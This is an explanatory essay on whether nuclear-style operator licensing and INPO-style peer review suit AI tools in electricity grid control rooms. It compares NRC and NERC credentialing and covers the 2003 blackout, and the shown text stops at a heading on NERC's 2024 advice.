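# Whether nuclear-style operator licensing and oversight is the right model for AI in grid control

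## How reactor operators and grid operators are authorised, and where AI enters

Small control-room crews run both nuclear reactors and electricity grids, and their members need formal credentials. In the United States, a reactor operator holds a personal licence, valid for one named plant, from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the government body that also licenses the reactors. A system operator, who runs part of the high-voltage grid in real time, holds a certificate from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes and enforces reliability standards for the grid. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves those standards and can order NERC to write new ones.

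Machine-learning tools are now entering grid control rooms, which raises the question of whether the grid should govern them with the stricter arrangements used in nuclear power. The idea is more an analogy than a worked-out proposal. There seems to be no draft rule that would impose reactor-style licences on grid AI, and most of the arguments come from related disputes over grid reliability, AI in control rooms generally, and AI inside nuclear plants.

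### What the two control rooms do

Operators in a reactor control room run a single machine. They start the reactor up, shut it down, and change its power by moving neutron-absorbing rods or altering the amount of boron dissolved in the cooling water. They also keep coolant flowing over the fuel, which still gives off heat after shutdown. US rules define a reactor's "controls" narrowly, as the apparatus that directly affects its power level or its reactivity (the tendency of the chain reaction to grow or die away).

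The bulk power system consists of the high-voltage transmission network and the large power plants connected to it. It has many owners, and each grid control room runs part of it. Generation has to match demand from moment to moment, voltages have to stay within range, and lines need enough spare capacity that the sudden loss of one does not overload the others. NERC's standards divide this work among three kinds of organisation. A balancing authority keeps generation and demand equal within its area. A transmission operator runs the lines and substations. A reliability coordinator watches a wider region and can direct the other two. The system operators at these organisations open and close circuit breakers remotely, instruct power plants to change output and, as a last resort, order utilities to cut customers off.

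### The reactor operator's licence

Part 55 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations contains the rules for reactor operators. The government's continuously updated online version, eCFR's *Operators' Licenses* (1987), includes amendments up to July 2026.

Candidates for a reactor operator's licence must apply through the company that runs the plant, which has to request the examinations, show that it needs another operator, and certify that the candidate has completed its training. Part 55 sets no minimum number of years in the industry, but it requires candidates to have carried out at least five significant control manipulations that affect reactivity or power, either on the plant itself or on a simulator that copies it. Training normally follows what the rules call a systems approach, in which the company analyses the job, derives learning objectives, builds the course and tests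 around them, and revises the course based on how graduates perform at work.

A physician then examines the candidate, and again every two years while they hold a licence. If an operator develops a permanent condition that breaches the medical standard, the company must tell the NRC within 30 days of learning of the diagnosis. The NRC can issue a conditional licence that accommodates the condition.

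The written examination draws its questions from 14 subjects, ranging from reactor theory and heat transfer to the plant's own instruments, interlocks, emergency systems and procedures. For senior operators, who direct the others, it also draws on seven more, including the operating limits in the plant's licence and the procedure for getting authority to change the plant's design. The company, rather than the NRC, may write, proctor and grade the examination, provided that it follows the NRC's examination standards and the NRC approves the questions beforehand.

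The candidate then takes an operating test, which consists of a walkthrough of the plant and a session that is usually on the simulator. The candidate has to read alarms, bring the reactor between shutdown and power, run the cooling systems in normal and emergency conditions, and work as part of the crew. If candidates use the simulator for their five manipulations, its physics must match the reactor's most recent load of fuel, and the company must keep testing it against the plant throughout its life. A candidate can reapply two months after a first failure, six months after a second, and two years after each later one.

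A reactor operator's licence covers the facility and controls it names. It lasts six years and ends early if the holder leaves the company. An operator who moves to another plant needs a new licence, although the NRC can waive examinations for someone with extensive recent experience at a comparable facility.

To keep a licence active, an operator must stand at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts in each calendar quarter. Anyone who falls short must complete 40 hours under supervision, including a full tour of the plant, before returning to duty. Requalification, the repeated training and testing that operators must pass to keep working, runs in cycles of no more than two years and includes a comprehensive written examination and an annual operating test. In the standard programme, crews rehearse 27 kinds of event. Most are physical failures such as leaks and lost pumps, but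 one is the malfunction of an automatic control system that affects reactivity, which crews practise on a two-year cycle. The programme must also keep each operator aware of changes to the plant's design and procedures. These last two requirements are relevant to AI tools, which can fail in unfamiliar ways and which suppliers update often.

The NRC makes it a condition of each plant's licence that, with few exceptions, the company let only licensed operators and senior operators manipulate the controls. Trainees may do so in the presence of a licensed operator, and others may help load fuel while a licensed senior operator directs them. The NRC can suspend or revoke an individual's licence for false statements, drug use or hazardous conduct, and wilful violations can bring criminal penalties.

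Much of the emphasis on simulators dates from the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Despite alarms and warnings, operators there did not recognise that the reactor was losing coolant (Hall, Joe and colleagues, 2022, *The evolution of the Human Systems and Simulation Laboratory in nuclear power research*). About 40 per cent of the fuel melted. Training simulators were uncommon at the time, and those in use were often too general to resemble the plant a trainee would later run. After the accident, the NRC required an onsite simulator at each plant and made a simulator examination a condition of the licence.

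### The rules around the operator, and how they are changing

An operator's licence makes sense only as part of a larger system. The plant has its own licence, which sets operating limits called technical specifications, and the crew follows written procedures for normal, abnormal and emergency conditions. The operating test checks that a candidate can work within those limits and procedures. The NRC stations resident inspectors at the plants, and the industry's Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) sends teams of peers to evaluate them. Nuclear software goes through a separate review, outside Part 55.

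The nuclear model is less uniform than the conventional reactor licence implies, because personal licensing has started to vary with the design of the reactor. The newer Part 53 covers what it calls self-reliant-mitigation facilities, plants whose design brings an accident under control without depending on the crew. eCFR's *Generally licensed reactor operators* grants a general licence to anyone whose job at such a plant may involve working the controls. That person does not apply individually to the NRC, though the agency can still suspend the licence for hazardous conduct or drug use. Individual licences remain where safety depends on the crew's actions. This is a graded approach, in which requirements are stricter where a failure could do more harm.

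The wider rules are also under revision. According to Power Magazine, the NRC issued a proposal on July 1, 2026 that bundles 17 changes to reactor licensing and oversight, under a May 2025 presidential order calling for wholesale revision of the agency's regulations. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, said in the agency's announcement that the proposal "strips out rigid frameworks". It covers Part 50, which contains the condition that only licensed people work the controls, but not Part 55, so the examinations and requalification cycle would stay in place. A separate proposal from the NRC (2026), dated June 23, would rewrite the fitness-for-duty rules, which supply the drug and alcohol limits used in Part 55. Anyone who recommends nuclear practice for the grid in late 2026 therefore has to specify which practice they mean, because the NRC itself regards some of the older requirements as an unnecessary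 burden.

### The system operator's certificate

The grid's rules also grew out of an accident. On August 14, 2003, a blackout that began in Ohio spread across parts of the Midwest, the Northeast and Ontario, an area home to about 50 million people. The joint US–Canadian investigation found that inadequate training of operating personnel was a factor in this blackout and earlier ones, and that poorly trained staff had failed to declare an emergency while they could still intervene (FERC, 2010). NERC's standards were voluntary then. Congress provided for mandatory ones in 2005, and FERC approved the first set in 2007.

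Two of the standards matter most for system operators. The first, NERC's *Operating Personnel Credentials* (PER-003-2), requires each reliability coordinator, transmission operator and balancing authority to staff its real-time desks with people who hold a valid NERC certificate for that kind of work. A reliability coordinator's staff must show competence in eight areas, including emergency operations, voltage, and the protection systems that disconnect faulty equipment, while balancing staff must show competence in four. Someone without a certificate may perform reliability tasks only under the direct supervision of a certified operator at the same desk, who keeps ultimate responsibility. The standard has no minor grade of violation, so a company that leaves one post without a certified operator has committed a severe one.

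To earn the certificate, a candidate must pass one of four examinations, which certified operators develop with help from test-design specialists. The examination tests knowledge of a role rather than of a particular company's network, so the certificate remains valid when its holder changes employer. The NERC programme then requires continuing education every three years. The PER standards do not require a medical examination.

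The second standard, NERC's *Operations Personnel Training* (PER-005-2), covers local knowledge. It requires each company to verify at least once that every system operator can perform each of the real-time reliability tasks assigned to that person. When the tasks change, the company has six months to verify that its operators can perform the new or altered ones. The standard also calls for a company-specific training programme that follows a systematic approach to training, the method Part 55 describes for reactors. This is the nearest thing the grid has to a plant-specific licence, but the employer checks the operators without a government examiner.

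Simulators are also used to train grid operators, though their role is smaller. In its 2007 order FERC told NERC to include them in training for organisations that control a significant share of load and generation, a directive repeated in FERC's *North American Electric Reliability Corporation; Order Approving Reliability Standard* (2014). The resulting NERC requirement applied to companies responsible for facilities with interconnection reliability operating limits, which are limits whose breach could start a cascade of failures across a wide area. These companies had to give their system operators emergency training on technology that reproduces the behaviour of the grid. The requirement appeared in those words in an earlier version of the training standard, and PER-005-2 keeps the substance. It allows "virtual technology" in place of a full simulator, and it applies to training, not to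 certification, which doesn't require passing a simulator test.

Oversight relies mainly on records. Companies keep rosters, certificate numbers, work schedules and training files, which regional bodies under NERC audit. FERC does not collect the training records itself. Another standard, PER-006-1, extends training beyond the grid control room. According to the contractor NAES, it requires power plant staff who control generators in real time and take instructions from system operators to learn how the protection systems work. Transmission companies also review one another voluntarily through the North American Transmission Forum (NATF).

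The European Union's system operation guideline, Regulation 2017/1485, requires each transmission system operator to train and certify its own real-time staff, which puts Europe even further from the reactor model than North America is.

| | Reactor operator (US) | System operator (North America) |
|---|---|---|
| Who issues the credential | The NRC, a government agency | NERC, under standards that FERC approves |
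| What it covers | A named facility and the controls listed in the licence | A type of grid role, with any employer |
| Examination | Written paper on reactor theory and the plant's own systems | One of four NERC examinations |
| Practical test | Plant walkthrough and, usually, simulator test before the licence | Employer verifies each assigned real-time task |
| Medical fitness | Examination at application and every two years | No requirement in the PER standards |
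| Staying qualified | Annual operating test, written examination in each cycle of up to two years, renewal after six years | Continuing education every three years, plus the employer's training |
| People without the credential | Trainees, in the presence of a licensed operator | Staff under direct supervision at the same desk |
| Who answers for a breach | The operator personally, and the company | The company, under the PER standards |

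The two systems in the table differ most in who checks operators. Both expect operators to know the local equipment, and both use the same training method to teach it. For reactors, the NRC approves the tests and can withdraw an individual's right to work. On the grid, an outside body tests general knowledge, the employer judges whether the person can do the job, and auditors later check the paperwork.

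### Where AI enters

Grid control rooms have long used automation, and it has long caused concern. The investigators of the 2003 blackout urged that operators, their supervisors and IT support staff learn to recognise and respond to abnormal behaviour in automated systems. FERC later told NERC to consider whether mandatory training should extend to the people who support the energy management system, the software through which operators see and control the network. Machine learning adds tools that learn their behaviour from data and may behave differently after retraining.

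Such tools can work in three modes, which differ in how much they leave to the operator: decision support, co-pilot and active control.

In decision support, the tool informs or recommends and a person decides. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a white paper from the organisation that runs most of the Texas grid, describes models that use past data, weather, consumer behaviour and grid measurements to improve forecasts. It also describes systems that give operators recommendations at critical moments. A bad forecast can still do harm, such as by leaving too few power plants ready for the evening, but only if a person makes a decision based on it.

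A co-pilot works alongside the operator through a whole task. In *Digital Twin + AI*, Choi, Jain and Zhang (2024) say that operators face too many displays and too much manual work as small solar, wind and battery installations multiply. They propose a virtual assistant for network operators that combines AI with a digital twin, a running software replica of the grid, and recommends what to do. ISON (2024), a brief from an international network of system operators, mentions more modest co-pilots, custom chatbots that help employees find their way through documents on desk procedures and protocols. It also lists faster analysis of possible equipment failures as a subject for research.

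Active control means the tool itself operates equipment, with or without a person's final approval. The familiar precedent is automatic generation control, which sends power plants signals every few seconds to raise or lower their output, without an operator approving each one. It is one of the functions in the field covered by *High Value Opportunities to Advance Automation in Electric Grid Control Rooms* (Cassiadoro, Kincic and colleagues, 2021). Existing systems of this kind follow fixed formulas that engineers can inspect, whereas an AI version would put a trained model in the same control loop.

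The middle mode, the co-pilot, is the hardest to classify. A co-pilot that proposes a switching sequence for the operator to carry out is an elaborate form of decision support. If the same product executes the sequence when the operator clicks "accept", it is exercising active control. That change may require only one menu setting, and a rule based on the vendor's label for the product would miss it.

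Nuclear rules do not require a human to make every adjustment either. Part 53 permits load following, in which a plant varies its output to suit the grid, as long as something can immediately refuse a demand that would endanger the plant. Under the eCFR text, this can be an operator, an automated control system, or an automatic protection system with extra-cautious settings.

### Person, software and company

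People who call for "nuclear-style" oversight of grid AI can mean at least three different things, and the differences show up in any concrete case. Suppose a transmission operator installs a model that recommends which lines to open when another line is close to overload.

Licensing the person would mean that an outside examiner must test each operator on the model before that operator can work with it. The test might include a simulator session in which the model gives a confident but wrong recommendation. This is the Part 55 approach, and it addresses the danger that a tired or over-trusting operator will follow bad advice.

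To approve the software, a regulator, or a laboratory acting for one, would examine the model before it goes into service and perhaps again after each retraining. The examination would look for faults that even a skilled operator could not be expected to notice, such as poor performance in weather absent from the training data. The PER standards include no such examination because they concern staff.

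Overseeing the company would mean having inspectors or visiting peers check whether it records the model's errors, whether the night shift hears about an update before it goes live, and whether managers press operators to accept recommendations they distrust. Resident inspectors and INPO provide this kind of oversight for reactors, and NERC's audits and NATF's reviews provide some of it for the grid.

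Nuclear plants are subject to all three at once, but a grid regulator could adopt any one without the others, and evidence for one may not support the others. For example, the Three Mile Island accident is a good reason to examine operators on a faithful simulator of their own plant, but it is little help in deciding whether a government agency should approve each new version of a forecasting model.

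## The case for taking nuclear oversight as the model

Engineers and researchers proposed nuclear oversight as a model for the grid soon after the 2003 blackout, before machine learning in control rooms was a concern. They wanted to reduce power cuts and hoped to copy one part of the nuclear system, INPO, which oversees companies. They said little about operator licences or software review.

Proponents of nuclear-style oversight for the grid argue that American reactors ran poorly in the 1970s and very well by the 2000s, in large part because of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). They reason that similar methods should work for grid companies, which also depend on one another because a failure in one network can spread to the next. Extending the argument to AI also requires that machine-learning tools fail in ways INPO's methods would catch. This extension doesn't need every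 earlier step to hold, because it depends less on how much INPO improved reactors than on what INPO does from week to week.

### From Three Mile Island to INPO

After the Three Mile Island accident of March 28, 1979, President Jimmy Carter appointed the Kemeny Commission to investigate. Its recommendations covered the NRC, the plants' owners, training and emergency planning. The American Academy of Arts & Sciences' *Key Reactor Accidents, Incidents, and Anomalies* groups most of the recommendations under four themes, as does Joseph Rees, who wrote a book on the industry's recovery: management involvement, normative systems (shared standards of conduct), learning from experience, and professionalism. A regulator would struggle to turn any of these into a rule that an inspector could check.

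The panel also recommended the body that became INPO, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010). The industry set it up within the year. Apt, Lave and Morgan (2006), three researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, made the fullest case for copying INPO in *Power Play*. They wrote that its members had a strong motive because executives feared losing their plants altogether, first after Three Mile Island and again after the Chernobyl disaster seven years later. The NRC reinforced that fear by shutting reactors run by the Tennessee Valley Authority, Philadelphia Electric and others until the companies improved their operations and equipment.

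### How INPO works

INPO evaluates each plant about every two years. Its evaluators watch staff handle exercises in a high-fidelity simulator and examine the organisation behind the crew, including whether head office gives the plant enough support. Members agree to make one senior executive clearly accountable for safe operation.

Between visits, INPO tracks a common set of measures, which it develops with the World Association of Nuclear Operators. They include the share of time a plant is online, unplanned automatic shutdowns, the performance of safety systems, fuel defects and industrial safety. Each type of plant has its own targets, and companies can tie a manager's pay to them. If a plant's results start to worsen, INPO sends help, including people from other utilities that have dealt with a similar problem.

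Members must also share information about what goes wrong. In 2005 FERC said INPO's programmes included an equipment failure database, event analysis, a national training academy and the accreditation of training. Plants and INPO lend each other staff. Equipment makers and plant designers sit on a supplier committee, and an advisory council includes people from aviation, insurance and other fields.

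INPO can't fine anyone, but the industry "ceded significant authorities to it", according to *Self-Regulatory Lessons From the US Commercial Nuclear Power Industry*, CISAC's announcement of a Stanford talk by INPO's former president, Admiral James Ellis. Ellis's slides list numerical grades, tough language, pressure from the rest of the industry, and insurance rates among the means of holding plants to account. Insurers have linked premiums to INPO's measures, so a poor result costs money. The grades are confidential, but executives at other companies learn who is doing badly. INPO's board consisted of 12 chief executives and presidents of power companies when Apt and colleagues wrote.

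The NRC backs up INPO's oversight with rules that set the minimum, while INPO sets higher targets. According to FERC's *Rules Concerning Certification of the Electric Reliability Organization* (2005), the NRC at that time used inspections and indicators reported by the companies to place each plant in one of five categories. The category determined the response, which could be an extra inspection, a meeting with management or an order to shut down. The NRC posted a summary online every quarter. A company that ignored INPO's private criticism therefore risked a public and far more expensive intervention later.

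### The proposal to copy it for the grid

At the first public technical session on the 2003 blackout, in Philadelphia, engineers discussed whether experts from different control rooms should audit one another's workplaces, as the nuclear industry did. Electricity Forum's *Electric Industry Is Urged to Be More Tightly Linked* reports that one power company manager there thought monitoring would achieve nothing without consequences and suggested fines or "public shunning". An editorial in the trade magazine Power Engineering also proposed INPO, the nuclear industry's peer-review body, as a model. Giberson, in *Alternatives To Mandatory Rules For The Electric Grid*, presented the editorial's idea as an alternative to binding rules. Some supporters of INPO thus hoped peer review would make regulation unnecessary, although in the nuclear industry it worked alongside a powerful regulator.

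Congress settled on binding rules in August 2005. The next month FERC asked the public how far the new system should follow nuclear practice. It asked whether to adopt an assessment programme like the NRC's, whether to keep a "reliability watch list" based on the NRC's categories, and which of INPO's programmes would make useful models. FERC also suggested it might station its own staff at companies with frequent or particularly serious violations, much as the NRC does with its resident inspectors. This was the closest the grid's regulator came to the full nuclear model of public ratings, on-site inspectors and peer review.

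Apt and colleagues report that most commenters spoke positively of INPO, while a third felt strongly that FERC had no business even discussing the idea. One objector said FERC was exceeding its authority. By contrast, a group of large electricity users told FERC to overcome the habit in economic regulation of tolerating "mediocre behavior". Apt and colleagues favoured the proposal themselves, and commenters who praised INPO did not necessarily support a grid version of it.

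Many of the supporters made it a condition that enforcement be kept separate from peer review. A company will describe its mistakes candidly to visiting peers only if the visit can't lead to a fine. Several organisations warned that sanctions would discourage companies from sharing information, and most wanted performance ratings kept confidential. Supporters also valued site visits, shared data on failures and operating errors, staff rotation between companies, and the involvement of senior managers.

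Apt and colleagues accepted the condition and built their proposal around it. They wanted one organisation to enforce minimum standards and another to promote best practice, preferably outside the standards body. NERC was the only applicant for the enforcement role, and they doubted that it would be demanding enough, because the industry would fund it and adopting a standard would require a two-thirds vote of its members, so weak performers could hold the standards down. In a working-paper version, *Can the U.S. have reliable electricity*, Apt, Lave and Morgan remarked that American air would probably be dirtier if an industry consensus group had set the pollution limits. NERC proposed fines of $1,000 to $200,000, with multipliers for egregious cases, while the 2003 blackout cost an estimated $6 billion.

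Apt and colleagues most sharply criticised NERC's proposed procedures for investigating blackouts, which required a search for technical causes but did not mention human or organisational ones. They pointed to an overloaded and poorly informed operator in the 1977 New York blackout, and to operator errors in 2003. INPO, by contrast, routinely evaluated such problems.

Some of the essay's statistics support its proposal less well. It reports that the average American customer lost power for 214 minutes a year, compared with 70 in the United Kingdom, 53 in France and 6 in Japan. But customers also lose power through faults on local distribution lines, and the 2005 law covers only the bulk power system. In the essay's own breakdown, which excludes major storms, mistakes by power company staff caused only 4 minutes of each hour of outage, compared with 24 for equipment failure. Better oversight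 of control rooms could prevent a rare, very large blackout and still barely change the annual average.

FERC issued its final rule in February 2006 and certified NERC that July (*Order Certifying North American Electric Reliability Corporation as the Electric Reliability Organization*, 2006). *Evolution of Electric Reliability Organization Model* (2025), a law-journal history, calls the arrangement a novel use of industry self-regulation and traces its later move towards risk-based compliance work. Like INPO, NERC relies on the industry's expertise to shape its standards, but it also punishes violations, the combination many commenters had warned against.

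### The grid's own version of peer review

The industry itself created the separate body, NATF, which began in 2006 with 16 members. By September 2012 it had 74, which accounted for about 80 per cent of the length of US and Canadian transmission lines at 100 kilovolts and above, and about 90 per cent of peak demand. These figures come from T&D World's *Grid* (2012), an article by NATF's chief executive, Tom Galloway.

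A NATF review lasts a week. About 20 people, mostly specialists from other member companies, visit the host, tell it how to improve its operations, and note what it does well so that others can copy it. Members also ask one another technical questions, draft recommended practices, and compare the availability of their lines by voltage and region. Galloway insists that the reviews "are not audits" and aim at excellence beyond what the mandatory standards require. This language is very close to INPO's. Galloway already knew the enforcement side that NATF was keeping out of its reviews when it chose him as its first president in 2011. He had run the compliance organisation at SERC, one of the regional bodies under NERC, and served as NERC's chief reliability officer.

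NATF gives the grid many of INPO's methods, but a member that receives a critical report from NATF has much less to lose than a reactor owner with a bad INPO grade. Membership is voluntary. Galloway's article describes feedback and comparison, but no overall grade for a company, no link to insurance premiums, and no penalty for a member that ignores its reviewers.

### Did INPO cause the improvement?

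American nuclear plants were online 58 per cent of the time when the Three Mile Island accident happened, and 91 per cent of the time by 2004. Apt and colleagues called INPO "a big part of the reason", and the whole proposal depends on that judgement. The rise of 33 percentage points after INPO's creation is large, but several other things that happened in those 25 years may have contributed to it.

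Experience was one reason American reactors improved. The economists Davis and Wolfram (2012), in *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency*, studied the output of almost every American power reactor. A 2011 draft of the paper, which used monthly data from 1970 to 2009, shows output rising steadily from near 50 per cent of design capacity to above 90 per cent. They report that researchers usually attribute most of this rise to learning by doing, as engineers found and fixed faults and staff became better at running complicated equipment. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) may well have helped plants learn faster, since its database exists for that purpose, but output was already rising before INPO was founded in 1979, and plants in other countries followed a similar path through the 1980s and 1990s.

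Between 1999 and 2007, utilities also sold 48 of the 103 reactors in the study to independent companies that sold power in competitive markets. Davis and Wolfram compared these reactors with the ones that utilities kept, before and after the sales. They associate deregulation and consolidation with a 10 per cent increase in operating performance, mainly because outages became shorter. *Electricity market deregulation and environmental regulation* (2019) replicated the finding that sold reactors produced more. The likely reason is that a regulated utility recovered its costs from customers even when its reactor stood idle, whereas an independent owner of a typical two-reactor plant lost about $120,000 in revenue for every hour offline. INPO oversaw both groups, so its work can't easily explain why the sold reactors improved more.

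The sales can't explain most of the long rise of 33 percentage points either. They began 20 years after the accident and involved fewer than half the reactors. A 10 per cent gain at those reactors would lift the national average by less than five percentage points.

The NRC can also claim some of the credit. In the late 1990s, under a new oversight programme, its inspectors found dozens of problems at several reactors, and ten reactors were out of service for a year or more between 1996 and 1998. INPO had been evaluating plants for over 15 years by then, and whatever it had told those companies in private, government inspectors still found serious problems. This episode supports nuclear-style oversight as a whole, but it weakens the case for copying INPO without the regulator.

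International comparisons offer more support for INPO. *Unbundling the Atom* (Benson, 2019) extended the analysis to reactors worldwide and found that the effects of market reform varied widely by country, with the clearest successes in the United States and Canada. American plants also substantially outperformed those in other rich countries, including some that had opened their electricity markets earlier and more fully. Something besides competition seems to have helped American plants, and INPO is one candidate. *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry* (2020), by the industry's trade association, NEI, lists INPO as one of several influences, alongside the utilities' own safety culture, a strong and independent NRC, and the NRC's decision to concentrate on the largest risks.

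These figures all measure output, but INPO's first purpose was safety, so the best evidence for it may be historical. In *Hostages of Each Other*, Rees traces how safety standards, operations and management changed after Three Mile Island, and judges the industry's self-regulation a surprising success. The book doesn't measure the size of the effect, but it supports the claim that peers can change how a company behaves, and the case for using the model in grid control depends on that claim. Supporters of the model would do better to rely on Rees than on the jump from 58 to 91 per cent, which is weak evidence for INPO.

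The work on ownership is also a reason for caution about the grid. Most states that deregulated their electricity markets opened generation to competition and separated it from transmission. Transmission owners mostly still recover their costs through regulated rates, much as reactor owners did before the sales. If commercial pressure helped get nuclear companies to act on INPO's advice, transmission owners will have less of that pressure to act on peer reviews.

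### Whether grid companies share the fear

Rees's title refers to the belief that made INPO possible, that one company's accident could end the whole industry. Apt and colleagues considered this shared danger the key to INPO's success. They also conceded that the owners of power lines and of coal and gas plants "have no reason to fear that a mishap would shut their plants". The government would never close the transmission network as a punishment, because the public can't live without it the way it can live without a particular reactor.

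They hoped that physical connection would supply the missing motive. A shortage of generation in Akron, Ohio, they wrote, can black out New York, so no company controls its own fate. But a careless reactor owner risked losing its own plant as well as everyone else's, whereas a careless transmission company may inflict much of the damage on its neighbours while they bear the cost of being careful. Interconnection therefore gives each company a stronger reason to want its neighbours reviewed than to submit to a demanding review itself.

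The same question arose after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, when a presidential commission considered a body like INPO for offshore drilling. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power a leader in safety* gives the commission's reasons for thinking the model might transfer. An oil company's reputation depended on the industry's worst performers, drilling required the government's permission, and no government body could match the companies' technical knowledge. Government bodies can't match grid companies' technical knowledge either, but the other two reasons apply to grid companies only in part, because customers can't choose another transmission network and officials can't withdraw permission to run the existing one.

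The size of the industry also matters. The commission noted that American reactors stood on only 66 sites and belonged to 26 utilities, few enough for the chief executives to know one another. NATF had almost three times as many members in 2012, and some transmission companies did not belong. The subtitle of Ellis's talk was about why the INPO model "can't be replicated", and a small industry facing a common threat of closure is hard to reproduce.

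AI could bring part of that threat back. Nobody will shut down the transmission network, but after a serious blackout a regulator could plausibly ban a whole class of AI tools from control rooms. Every company that relied on those tools would then lose them because of one company's carelessness, and suppliers could lose their entire market. The fear would still be milder than in the nuclear case, because a grid company could return to its older methods, at least while its staff remembered them. Suppliers would fear a ban most, which suggests giving them a larger role than the advisory one they have at INPO.

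### Extending the argument to AI

Apt and colleagues wanted their best-practice organisation to invite software designers, and to share experience of automated systems for recovering from failures and of instruments that monitor and control the flow of power. They did not write about AI, but machine-learning tools fit that description and have features that make the case for pooled, outside oversight stronger than it was in 2006.

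A good AI tool rarely makes serious mistakes, so it is hard for any one company to study them. Suppose a model recommending switching actions gives a dangerous answer once in 20,000 uses, and each control room consults it ten times a day. One company would see a dangerous answer about once every five and a half years, and its staff might treat it as a fluke or not recognise it at all. Seventy companies using the same model would see about 13 a year in total, enough to reveal that the errors cluster in, say, ice storms or periods of very low demand. INPO's practice of collecting and analysing failures from every plant suits this problem well, and would be useful even if INPO had never raised reactor output.

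Sharing matters even more if many companies buy from one supplier. A faulty update could then mislead operators in several control rooms on the same day. This would be a common-mode failure, in which one fault defeats safeguards that were supposed to be independent. A neighbouring operator who would normally question a strange decision may be looking at the same wrong recommendation. Each company's own tests might miss the danger because they cover only one control room at a time.

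Operators may also trust a tool too much because it is nearly always right. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it, is hard to detect from training records, because an operator can pass a course on the tool and still defer to it on a night shift. INPO's evaluators watch nuclear plant operators work in a simulator. Evaluators for the grid could do the same, include a wrong recommendation in the exercise, and then ask what usually happens to an operator who rejects the tool's advice and turns out to be mistaken. If managers treat that as a worse offence than following bad advice, more operator training won't solve the problem.

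Operators may also get out of practice. Someone who has accepted a tool's switching plans for three years may be slow to produce one without it, and will have to when the tool fails or the situation is too unusual for it. The employer is poorly placed to judge how much skill its operators have lost, because it bought the tool partly to save their time and would have to pay for the extra practice. Reviewers from another company don't have this conflict of interest, and could switch the tool off during an exercise and compare the crew's performance with that of crews elsewhere.

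Oversight modeled on INPO would require measures common to all companies, and AI tools have no measure as simple as the percentage of time a reactor is online. A low rate of overridden recommendations may mean that the tool is excellent or that nobody is checking it. Reviewers would have to examine individual cases to see how often operators rejected good advice and how often they accepted bad advice, and companies would have to record those cases in the same way.

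The nuclear experience is also a reason to put a regulator behind the reviewers. The NRC's power to close a plant gave companies a reason to listen to INPO, and the long outages of the 1990s suggest that private criticism was sometimes not enough. The equivalent for grid AI would be the power to order a tool out of service until its owner corrected the fault. That would be a much smaller step than closing a reactor, because the lines and power plants would keep running if operators could still run them without the tool.

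## The case for keeping the grid's own rules and leaving decisions to certified operators

The alternative to a nuclear-style regime is to leave the grid's rules roughly as they are. On this view, an AI tool is one more piece of control-room software. A certified system operator decides whether to act on its output, and the operator's employer answers to NERC and FERC if the result breaks a reliability standard. A new licence would add little, because a person and a company are already responsible, whatever software they use.

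NERC and the grid companies mostly stated this position while discussing what AI could do for them, not in reply to a proposal for reactor-style licences.

### Rules that judge the result

Many of NERC's operating standards specify an outcome and leave the method to the company. If the flow on a group of lines passes a limit whose breach could start a cascade of failures, the company must bring it back within a set time of no more than 30 minutes. This duty is the same whether the operator relied on a neural network, a spreadsheet or experience. US law allows penalties of more than $1 million a day for each violation, and a company can't pass that liability to its software supplier on the grounds that the model gave bad advice.

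Rules of this kind stay useful as technology changes. A standard that limits the flow on a line applies whether a company uses neural networks for load forecasting or the language models that grid companies are trying now. A standard written in 2018 to govern how companies test those neural networks would barely apply to language models.

The rules also put people between a recommendation and the equipment. NERC defines an operating instruction as a command by operating personnel, and its communications standard requires whoever receives a spoken instruction to repeat it back and get confirmation. So if an AI tool drafts an instruction for a power plant or a substation crew, at least two people have a chance to notice that it makes no sense. The protection is weaker for circuit breakers that the operator opens remotely, since nobody else has to agree.

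NERC's training standard, PER-005-2, also applies to some AI tools, because a tool can change one of the real-time tasks that a company must verify its operators can perform. But the company decides whether the task has changed, and it has six months to verify its operators, so a crew could use a new tool all winter before anyone confirmed that they understood it. Defenders of the existing system could accept an amendment requiring verification before first use, which would close this gap without a government examiner or a personal licence.

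### Software that already fails

Grid operators have depended on fallible software for decades, and their experience with the state estimator is probably the best argument for the existing approach. Measurements reach the control room from thousands of points, some of them wrong and some missing. The state estimator works out which set of voltages across the network fits them best. In the usual method it searches for the state *x* that minimises

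Σ (zᵢ − hᵢ(x))² / σᵢ²

where zᵢ is a measurement, hᵢ(x) is the value that the network model predicts for it, and σᵢ is the measurement's typical error. A large leftover difference between measurement and prediction suggests a faulty meter or a breaker whose position the model has wrong. Other programs start from this estimate, simulate the loss of each important line or power plant, and warn the operator if any single loss would overload something else.

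State estimators sometimes find no solution, or a poor one, and NERC's standards allow for this. Transmission operators must assess the state of their system at least every 30 minutes, keep a procedure for dealing with poor data and poor analysis, and run a separate monitor that alerts staff when the alarm software has stopped. System operators have authority over planned maintenance on their monitoring tools, so they can refuse it when grid conditions are difficult. If the estimator is down, they can use raw measurements and studies prepared earlier, or ask the reliability coordinator to make the assessment. No regulator licenses state estimators. Companies plan for their failure, and defenders of the current rules want them to plan for the failure of AI tools in the same way.

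The industry learned some of this from the 2003 blackout. MISO, the Midwest grid organisation, was then the reliability coordinator for FirstEnergy, the Ohio utility where the trouble began. According to the US–Canadian investigation, MISO's state estimator stopped giving usable results shortly after noon because its model still counted a line as in service after it had gone out. An analyst turned off the trigger that ran the program every five minutes, corrected the problem, forgot to turn the trigger back on, and went to lunch. The estimator returned to full automatic operation at 16:04, about two minutes before the cascade started. FirstEnergy's alarm software failed at 14:14. Its operators had the final say all afternoon, but for more than an hour nobody in the control room knew about the failure.

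That history partly supports the defenders, because the remedy was a monitor on the alarm software and better procedures, neither of which requires a reactor-style licence. It also exposes a weakness in the comparison with AI. A malfunctioning state estimator usually leaves evidence, such as a calculation that won't converge or a large mismatch with the meters. A trained model can return an answer in its usual format, with its usual apparent confidence, even when conditions are unlike anything in its training data. To manage it like a state estimator, a company would need an equivalent warning that the model's answer may be unreliable.

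### What NERC advised in 2024

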